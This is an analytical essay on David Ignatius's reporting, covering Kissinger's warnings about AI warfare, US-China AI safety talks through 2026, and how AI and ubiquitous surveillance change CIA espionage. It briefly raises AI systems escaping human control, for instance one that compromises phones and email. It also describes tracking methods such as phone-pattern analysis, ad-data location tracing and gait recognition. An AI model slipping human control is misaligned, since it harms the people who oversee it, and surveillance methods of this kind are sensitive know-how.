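On 16 November 2022, two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Kissinger spoke by video to a forum at Washington National Cathedral. He was 99 and said he had become "obsessed" with limiting the destructive power of AI. If the leading powers could not find a way to do so, he said, "it is simply a mad race for some catastrophe". Ignatius reported the speech in *Why Artificial Intelligence is Now a Primary Concern for Henry Kissinger*.

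Kissinger, who had negotiated the 1972 SALT treaty capping American and Soviet nuclear weapons, compared AI with those weapons. He thought AI weapons, unlike nuclear ones, could activate themselves when they perceived a danger and pick their own targets. He also expected AI to change war as it had changed chess, where programs make devastatingly effective moves that no human would consider. In war, a commander who cannot follow a machine's reasoning has no quick way to tell a brilliant plan from a malfunction, and neither does the enemy who must decide how to respond. Kissinger said people were already living among machines "whose real thinking we may not know", and asked how anyone could build restraints into them.

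Ignatius overstated AI's progress when he told the audience that fighter planes could already fight air battles without human intervention. At the time, AI had beaten a human pilot only in a simulator. But he presented this as the beginning of a process that would be "mind-boggling" in 50 years, and he was right about the general direction.

Kissinger then suggested how Joe Biden might open a conversation with Xi Jinping. Biden would say that the two of them, uniquely in history, could destroy the world by their decisions on AI-driven warfare, and that neither could gain a one-sided advantage in it. He would therefore propose starting with the principle "that we will not fight a high-tech war against each other".

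Kissinger's argument depends mostly on the claim that neither side can gain an advantage, but he gave no reason for it in the remarks that Ignatius reported. The claim is also hard to reconcile with a report for which he had written a foreword two months earlier, which said that China could gain an enormous advantage. A defender could answer that one side might win the economic competition while neither could win a war. That is plausible for two countries with nuclear weapons, but in that case nuclear weapons rule out victory, as they did before AI.

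He made a more modest practical proposal that each government create "relatively small institutions" to inform its leaders about the dangers, and that these institutions might stay in touch about how to reduce them. Neither side would have to give up a weapon or admit inspectors, so the plan is much easier to accept than a treaty. It also avoids the hardest problem in AI arms control, which is verification. Satellite images could be used to count the missile silos that SALT limited, but they cannot show what software a drone is running.

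### How much of this Ignatius endorsed

Ignatius told his readers that the forum was part of the Nancy and Paul Ignatius Program, which honors his parents. He did not mention that he co-hosted it with the cathedral's dean and Judge Amy Ignatius, which The Georgetowner reported in *Man, Machine, and God*. The omission is small, but his role as a host helps explain why the column reads more like an account of a guest's speech than an examination of it.

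The other speakers, Schmidt and Anne Neuberger, a White House adviser on cyber and emerging technology, echoed Kissinger's concerns. Ignatius described Schmidt as Kissinger's "guide" to AI, and Schmidt and Kissinger had written a book on it with the MIT professor Daniel Huttenlocher. Schmidt therefore influenced much of what Ignatius wrote about restraint, as well as much of what he wrote in 2022 about losing to China.

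The pledge and the linked institutions are Kissinger's ideas, and Ignatius does not say in the column that he supports them. Ignatius himself wrote that AI's powers could be "far more devastating than even the biggest bomb". He also gave the main reason for pessimism, which is that China had long resisted nuclear arms control. American officials told him that it would not discuss limits until it had as many weapons as the United States and Russia. Asked whether he was optimistic, Kissinger said that he was, in the sense that failure would destroy humanity and "we have no choice". Ignatius ended the column with that answer, though it gives little reason to expect success.

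His own position is clearer in his remarks to the Washington AI Network audience in May 2024. The builders of advanced AI who answered "I don't know" had been asked partly about "super intelligence", which he described as large language models talking to each other and beginning to do things that nobody can predict. The term more often means AI that far surpasses people at almost everything. He concluded from their answer that the smartest people in government and business should meet to discuss the technology. "We better understand them before the models understand us," he said. He did not call for a treaty, a pause or a law.

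This was a sound description of the experts' uncertainty. Two years later, the Carnegie Endowment pointed out that models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found software security flaws that experts had missed for decades. If developers could not predict what these systems would do, negotiators could hardly write detailed limits on them in advance. That is a decent argument for starting with regular contact, as Kissinger wanted.

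### The talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, two years after the cathedral forum, Biden and Xi agreed that people rather than AI should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the closest Biden came to the conversation Kissinger had imagined for him, but the agreement covered only nuclear weapons, which Kissinger considered the easier problem.

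The official dialogue on AI safety then lapsed. In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start a new one. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* describes the agreement as a promise to end a two-year freeze. Bessent counted the planned talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements.

The reasons for talking had changed by then. Kissinger feared that the two countries would fight each other with AI. The Carnegie Endowment argued that anyone could misuse a powerful model from San Francisco or Shenzhen to cause catastrophic harm. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) likewise recommended talks on cyberattacks, help with making weapons, and unreliable systems. It advised the governments to exchange technical practices without attempting anything like arms control or discussing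 export controls. It also recommended that each side send technical experts along with its senior officials, since the Geneva meeting had stalled. This agenda is more realistic than Kissinger's because rivals can cooperate on such problems without giving up any military power, but it leaves out most of what worried him.

When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But the Chinese government's statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "AI".

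The incident channel is the closest thing so far to Kissinger's linked institutions. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that, before the two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he also expected the sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. But a channel needs people at both ends who know what to report and how to respond to a warning. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither government had publicly said who would staff it or what would follow an alert. The channel also does not educate each country's leaders, as Kissinger's institutions were supposed to do.

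No one has adopted Ignatius's principle that the two countries will not fight a high-tech war. After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Bessent announced a narrower agreement between Trump and Xi to keep humans involved in military decisions. In the interview that AsiaOne carried, he first spoke of "any military decisions", but then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions" and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. A rule about major operations would allow a general to order an attack and leave thousands of drones to choose their own targets. Even the broader version might not change much, since the officer who approved Maven's detections in rapid succession was a human involved in a military decision.

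In September Trump said he did not want new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership in AI. In Shenzhen he opposed global rules on AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

This is almost the opposite of what Ignatius described in 2022, when he expected China to refuse limits until it had caught up. With AI, the United States, which thinks it is ahead, has been more reluctant to accept them. Xi's position may also be tactical, since the country that is behind gains most if the one ahead slows down. The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the summit of the Group of 20 large economies in Miami.

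## His 2025 report on how surveillance and AI change spying

Ignatius spent several months asking former CIA officers whether their profession could survive advances in surveillance and AI. He published the results in the Washington Post on 10 July 2025 as "A band of innovators reimagines the spy game for a world with no cover", which the blog Station HYPO reprinted. He concluded that the CIA needs "an entirely new tool kit" and that human spies in the field will become rare.

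### Cover, tradecraft and permanent data

Ignatius wrote that spying has always depended on cover, which hides a spy's identity, and tradecraft, the techniques that hide a spy's movements, meetings and messages. CIA case officers, who recruit and handle foreign informants, learned to take long, roundabout "surveillance detection routes" before a meeting and to go ahead only if they were sure nobody was following them.

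Permanent data breaks tradecraft because a security service can identify an officer's informant without having followed the officer at the time. Glenn Chafetz, a former CIA station chief, described the old rule to Ignatius: "If you didn't get caught red-handed, you didn't get caught." In a dead drop, one person leaves a package in a hidden place and another collects it later. If an officer leaves a package on Monday and the informant collects it a week later, cameras may record both visits. A security service that begins to suspect the officer a year later can search the old footage for anyone else who went there.

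Cover identities have a similar problem. An officer posing as a banker now needs an online history that goes back years without gaps. Having no phone or social media profile doesn't help them hide, because so few people live that way. "The more you try to hide, the more you stand out," said Aaron Brown, a former Army Ranger and CIA case officer who is the column's main character.

Intelligence agencies call the problem ubiquitous technical surveillance. The FBI defines it as the widespread collection of data and use of analytic methods to connect people to things, events or locations. That definition comes from *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Mitigate the Effects* (2025), which the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General released the month before the column. The data falls into five groups: images, electronic signals (such as those from phones), financial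 records, travel records and online activity.

The audit also describes a case that supports Ignatius's argument better than most of his own examples. In 2018, seven years before Ignatius's report, a hacker working for the "El Chapo" drug cartel watched people going in and out of the American embassy in Mexico City and picked out an FBI official. The hacker used the official's phone number to get his calls and location, then used the city's cameras to follow him and see whom he met. According to the FBI agent on the case, the cartel used this information to intimidate potential informants and witnesses, and killed some of them.

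### Gait recognition, burner phones and a secret base

Ignatius began with gait recognition, which identifies people by how they walk. Brown had warned his colleagues about it on an internal CIA blog in 2018, and one of them called the warning "threat porn". Ignatius thought the warning had proved "chillingly accurate" and cited FarSight, a system that combines face, gait and body shape. He reported that it was 83 percent accurate in verifying a person at up to 1,000 meters, and 65 percent accurate with the face obscured.

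Both figures come from *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (Liu, Chimitt and colleagues, 2025) and measure only verification, which means comparing two sets of recordings and deciding whether they show the same person. The researchers set the system to wrongly accept one in every 1,000 pairs of different people. At that setting, it recognized 83.1 percent of true matches when the face was visible and 65.0 percent when it wasn't. The footage was recorded from various angles and distances, up to 1,000 meters.

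Finding a spy in a crowd is harder, because the system must compare each passerby with everyone on a list and also detect when the passerby isn't on it. In that test, with a list of around a thousand people and a setting that raises a false alarm for one stranger in 100, FarSight missed 44.9 percent of the listed people whose faces were visible and 69.3 percent of those whose faces weren't. In a city whose cameras record a million passersby a day, that setting would produce about 10,000 false alarms daily. Gait recognition alone, the subject of Brown's warning, missed about three-quarters of the listed people even in the easier footage.

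Judging by FarSight, Ignatius exaggerated when he wrote that spies have "literally no place to hide". But Brown was right about where the technology is heading. In the easier footage, an earlier version of the system verified only 18.9 percent of people by their gait, while the new one verified 66.3 percent. A security service can also narrow its search. Interviewed for TechStuff's *The Story* (2025), a podcast episode released that October, Ignatius imagined China recording everyone who enters the American embassy and then looking for those people around the country. Such a system would have 50 chances to recognize an officer who walks past 50 cameras, and phone records could rule out many of the false alarms.

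An unnamed intelligence source told Ignatius about the second case. More than a decade earlier, the CIA had given burner phones to a network of spies in a Middle Eastern country and told them to switch the phones on only to send operational messages. The local security service found the network by writing an algorithm to look for rarely used phones.

He didn't name the country, but the story resembles what happened in Lebanon. According to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA forced to curb spying in Lebanon* (2011), Lebanese security singled out CIA informants by analyzing phone company records of numbers called, call lengths and locations. An Associated Press report from the same month, carried by CBS News, describes how Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia and political party, had earlier hunted for Israel's spies by looking for phones that were used rarely, or only briefly and from the same places.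 Hezbollah then needed ordinary detective work to figure out who in the area had secrets worth selling. The whole effort took years and required commercial software, but nothing like today's AI.

The third case concerns advertising data. Many apps collect a smartphone's advertising identifier and location, which data brokers then sell. In 2016 Mike Yeagley, a data scientist in that business, bought Syrian phone data to see whether it could help refugees. On a whim, he looked for phones that had spent time near Fort Bragg, North Carolina, home of the most secret American special operations forces, and had later appeared in Syria. He found a cluster of them at an abandoned Lafarge cement plant, which was the secret headquarters of the American task force fighting the Islamic State. Military commanders assumed he had hacked or intercepted the data, but he told them he had bought it.

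Ignatius could vouch for the base's secrecy because he had visited several times as an embedded reporter and couldn't walk more than 50 yards without an escort. The account of the discovery comes from Yeagley, and Poulson, who also interviewed him, tells it in much the same way. Pixel Envy's *Joseph Cox Interviews Mike Yeagley* points out that Yeagley has an interest in raising alarm, since he sits on the board of Unplugged, which sells a private phone.

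Later events have supported him, though, and they make Ignatius's ending seem too optimistic. He wrote that the military "quickly tightened phone security" after Yeagley's warning. But a review that the Pentagon's inspector general launched in 2024 found the loophole still open in military-issued phones, according to the Financial Times' *US military smartphones targeted through roaming and ad tech* (2026). Satter (2026) wrote in *US troops are reportedly being targeted using location data, Pentagon says* that military officials had received reports of enemies using such data to target American forces in war zones. One American official told the Financial Times that actors linked to Iran had tracked phones in Iraqi Kurdistan this way during the 2026 war. Another denied that tracking had played a significant part in any attack. Military officials did not confirm until September 2026, ten years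 after Yeagley's discovery, that they had turned off advertising trackers on a range of devices, according to The Straits Times' *US military turns off ad trackers on devices amid Middle East targeting* (2026).

### The CIA's attempts at reform

The CIA's worst technological failure in the column was a badly designed system for communicating with informants. The agency used websites that looked like fan pages, including an Iranian soccer site, a Rasta music page and a site for Star Wars fans. Ignatius explained on the podcast that the sites were all built the same way, so anyone who understood one could find the others. Iran worked this out around 2010 and China soon afterwards, and by 2012 they had largely destroyed the agency's networks in both countries.

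Duyane Norman came back from overseas in 2014 to a senior operations job, while the CIA was still recovering. He persuaded his superiors to let him build a "station of the future" at his next post, to test digital methods of spying and of avoiding detection. He told Ignatius that it had some successes, but he came to think that the idea of a station, usually an office inside an embassy, was too confining. When he retired in 2019, he told the director, Gina Haspel, that she was "the CEO of Kodak", the film company that digital photography ruined. He told Ignatius that the CIA had been trying to build "faster horses".

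Chafetz tried from headquarters, where in 2018 he became the first "Chief of Tradecraft" in the operations directorate. The job succeeded a working group on ubiquitous technical surveillance, which had replaced one on cameras. The names show that the agency gradually understood that payments, apps and Wi-Fi mattered as well. But many officers had joined before mobile phones existed, and a training instructor admonished Chafetz that new officers "still need to learn the basics". Chafetz thought the basics could now give an operation away. He retired in 2019 too.

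A CIA spokesperson replied that the digital environment offered as many opportunities as challenges, and that the agency was "exploiting many of the same technologies to recruit spies and steal information". Ignatius said on the podcast that the agency denied being as far behind as he had suggested, and he conceded that "faster horses" was "a little unfair".

Ignatius's account is harsh for a columnist often accused of deferring to the CIA, but Norman and Chafetz had left six years before it appeared. Brown, who according to the column left in 2021, praised the younger officers working on the problem. Ignatius also gave the podcast's host a good counterexample. In late 2021, when European governments and even Ukraine doubted that Russia would invade, American intelligence was reading Russian intentions "like a phone book". An agency in Kodak's condition would have struggled to do that, though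 Ignatius added that it still wasn't clear how the Americans knew.

### What the start-ups sell

Ignatius looked at nearly a dozen new companies, most of them founded by former CIA or military officers. Cape, which former Special Forces sergeant John Doyle started in 2022, runs a mobile network that shuffles phone identifiers among thousands of customers so that an eavesdropper can't tell whose signal is whose. The Financial Times reported a case that shows the need for such protection. During the Iran war, Middle Eastern phone networks blocked a wave of requests for the locations of particular phones, sent through SS7, an old system that networks use to exchange information. Citizen Lab's *How Iran Uses Cellular Infrastructure to Target US Military Phones* (2026) records that the researcher Gary Miller, who linked some of the requests to an Iranian operator, later discussed the problem with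 Cape.

Strider Technologies looks for spies by reading Chinese data. Ignatius explained that the Chinese government leaves much of it unencrypted because it wants to watch its own citizens. He doubted that an outside company could access this data until Eric Levesque, a Strider co-founder, showed him a trail from a Western researcher to a Chinese talent-recruitment program to a front company for China's Ministry of State Security.

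Strider's customers can use the same method to screen job applicants. Levesque gave the example of a software engineer with an American PhD and asked, among other things, who in China had read or cited the engineer's papers. Scientists can't choose their readers, so such a link is weak evidence of anything. Ignatius didn't ask how often the system casts suspicion on innocent people.

Other companies sell tools for analysis or influence. Scale AI's Donovan, named after William Donovan, who led the CIA's wartime predecessor, searches large collections of data for trends and anomalies. Vannevar Labs advertises tools to "influence adversary behavior".

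Brown's company Lumbra, which launched in March 2025, is the most ambitious. He wants to build a "central nervous system" that connects powerful AI models to AI agents, which would build their own tools for gathering data. He reasons that when a leader makes a decision, somebody has to carry it out, and that doing so leaves a trace in data. He gave the hypothetical example of finding every AI researcher, reading all their papers and assessing what threat their work might pose to the United States.

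Brown also imagines a "Case Officer in a Box", a large language model such as Claude running offline on a device that fits in a backpack. Someone could leave it anywhere, and it would question an informant in his own language. In Ignatius's example, it asks an Iranian scientist which building his laboratory was in, whether he worked on neutron triggers for a bomb, and where on a map he last saw one.

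Ignatius expected the idea to work better in a film than in the field. Cooper Wimmer, a celebrated CIA recruiter, told him nobody would trust a bot with their life. The informant would suspect that his own country's security service had planted the bot. Brown accepted that recruiting someone will probably always take a person who can win his trust, but he thought technology could greatly increase what the recruit achieves afterwards.

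Many of Ignatius's sources sell the kind of tools he thinks the CIA needs, although he mentions no such interest for Norman or Chafetz. Brown runs Lumbra and introduced Ignatius to other founders, including Cape's. Wimmer works for Strider. Strider's *Washington Post Opinion* reprints Ignatius's praise as publicity. Ignatius took Strider's openness with him as a sign that it was confident of keeping its access to Chinese data, but a company looking for customers has another reason to be open with a Post columnist. He disclosed these people's jobs and warned that some of the ventures "won't pan out" and that nobody could yet know how many would matter.

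He was more worried on the podcast than in print. He repeated his concern about depending on private owners such as Elon Musk and added that the government could use facial recognition and similar tools against Americans. He still called the revolution "needed and beneficial" and thought it would be a mistake to stop because of the danger.

### Whether human spies will become rare

Ignatius ended the column by predicting that the CIA will occasionally risk the lives of an officer and an informant to get an especially precious secret in person, but that "the future of espionage is written in zeros and ones". At an earlier Aspen Institute event, he had instead hoped that the United States would get better at recruiting people, which he said it had never been as good at. He thought the greatest intelligence operations had involved such recruitment.

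Thomas Mulligan, a RAND researcher who served in the CIA from 2008 to 2014, partly as a case officer in Latin America, disagrees with Ignatius in the agency's journal. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026) cites Ignatius as one of those who think technology threatens the whole business of human intelligence. Mulligan accepts most of this diagnosis and describes an even worse problem. He argues that permanent data matters because AI can now search it without human help. Small drones could follow every suspected officer around the clock, and software could flag each stranger the officer passes as a possible "brush pass", a quick exchange of material between two people walking by each other.

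Mulligan nonetheless expects human intelligence to become more important, for three reasons:

- **Advantage.** AI will make technical spying cheap for everyone, as has already happened with satellite pictures, so it will give no country much of an edge. The edge will come from what only people can get, such as a leader's intentions or files on a computer with no network connection. He compares this to betting on horses. Once every serious gambler has the same statistical models, instinct about a particular horse pays again.
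- **Disinformation.** A government could hide its real phone calls among ten times as many AI-generated fakes. An eavesdropper would hear them all without knowing which to believe, but an informant inside might know which calls took place.
- **Communication.** Deepfakes and AI attacks on encryption may make electronic messages untrustworthy. Dead drops and brush passes don't use electronics, and they would still work if people lost control of an AI system that had compromised phones and email.

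The second reason is weaker than it looks, because people can lie with AI's help too. Mulligan warns that an informant can use a large language model to invent plausible reports and matching fake documents. He suggests using AI to check on informants, and even having an "AI officer" handle first contact with strangers who walk into an embassy offering secrets. These suggestions are surprisingly close to Brown's box, given that Mulligan defends human spies.

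The two men hardly disagree about the number of spies. Mulligan's first argument is about the value of one more piece of human intelligence, and he writes that it is compatible with the total supply falling. The CIA could have fewer spies and value each of them more.

Ignatius and Mulligan disagree about whether the old methods still work. Ignatius wrote that following the old rules "can get you killed", while Mulligan expects a case officer's work to remain recognizable. Mulligan gives the example of an officer who glues a memory card inside a paper cup and tosses it on the ground. So many people litter that no security service could investigate every cup, but Mulligan admits that it could investigate every cup dropped by someone it already suspects. He therefore wants more officers under non-official cover, such as those posing as businesspeople rather than diplomats. Ignatius had reported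 that these officers were becoming easier to spot because they need an authentic digital past.

Ignatius has the stronger case here. Mulligan's three reasons don't show that an officer can meet an informant safely, because a secret can be extremely valuable and still be out of reach. Mulligan relies on cover to make such meetings safe, but he doesn't explain how an officer could acquire a convincing online history. However, Ignatius offers no figures to show that human spying is declining, and the CIA doesn't publish any. Human observers were still among the sources that experts thought Iran might have used to find Americans in 2026, along with phone tracking, hotel reviews and Facebook posts.
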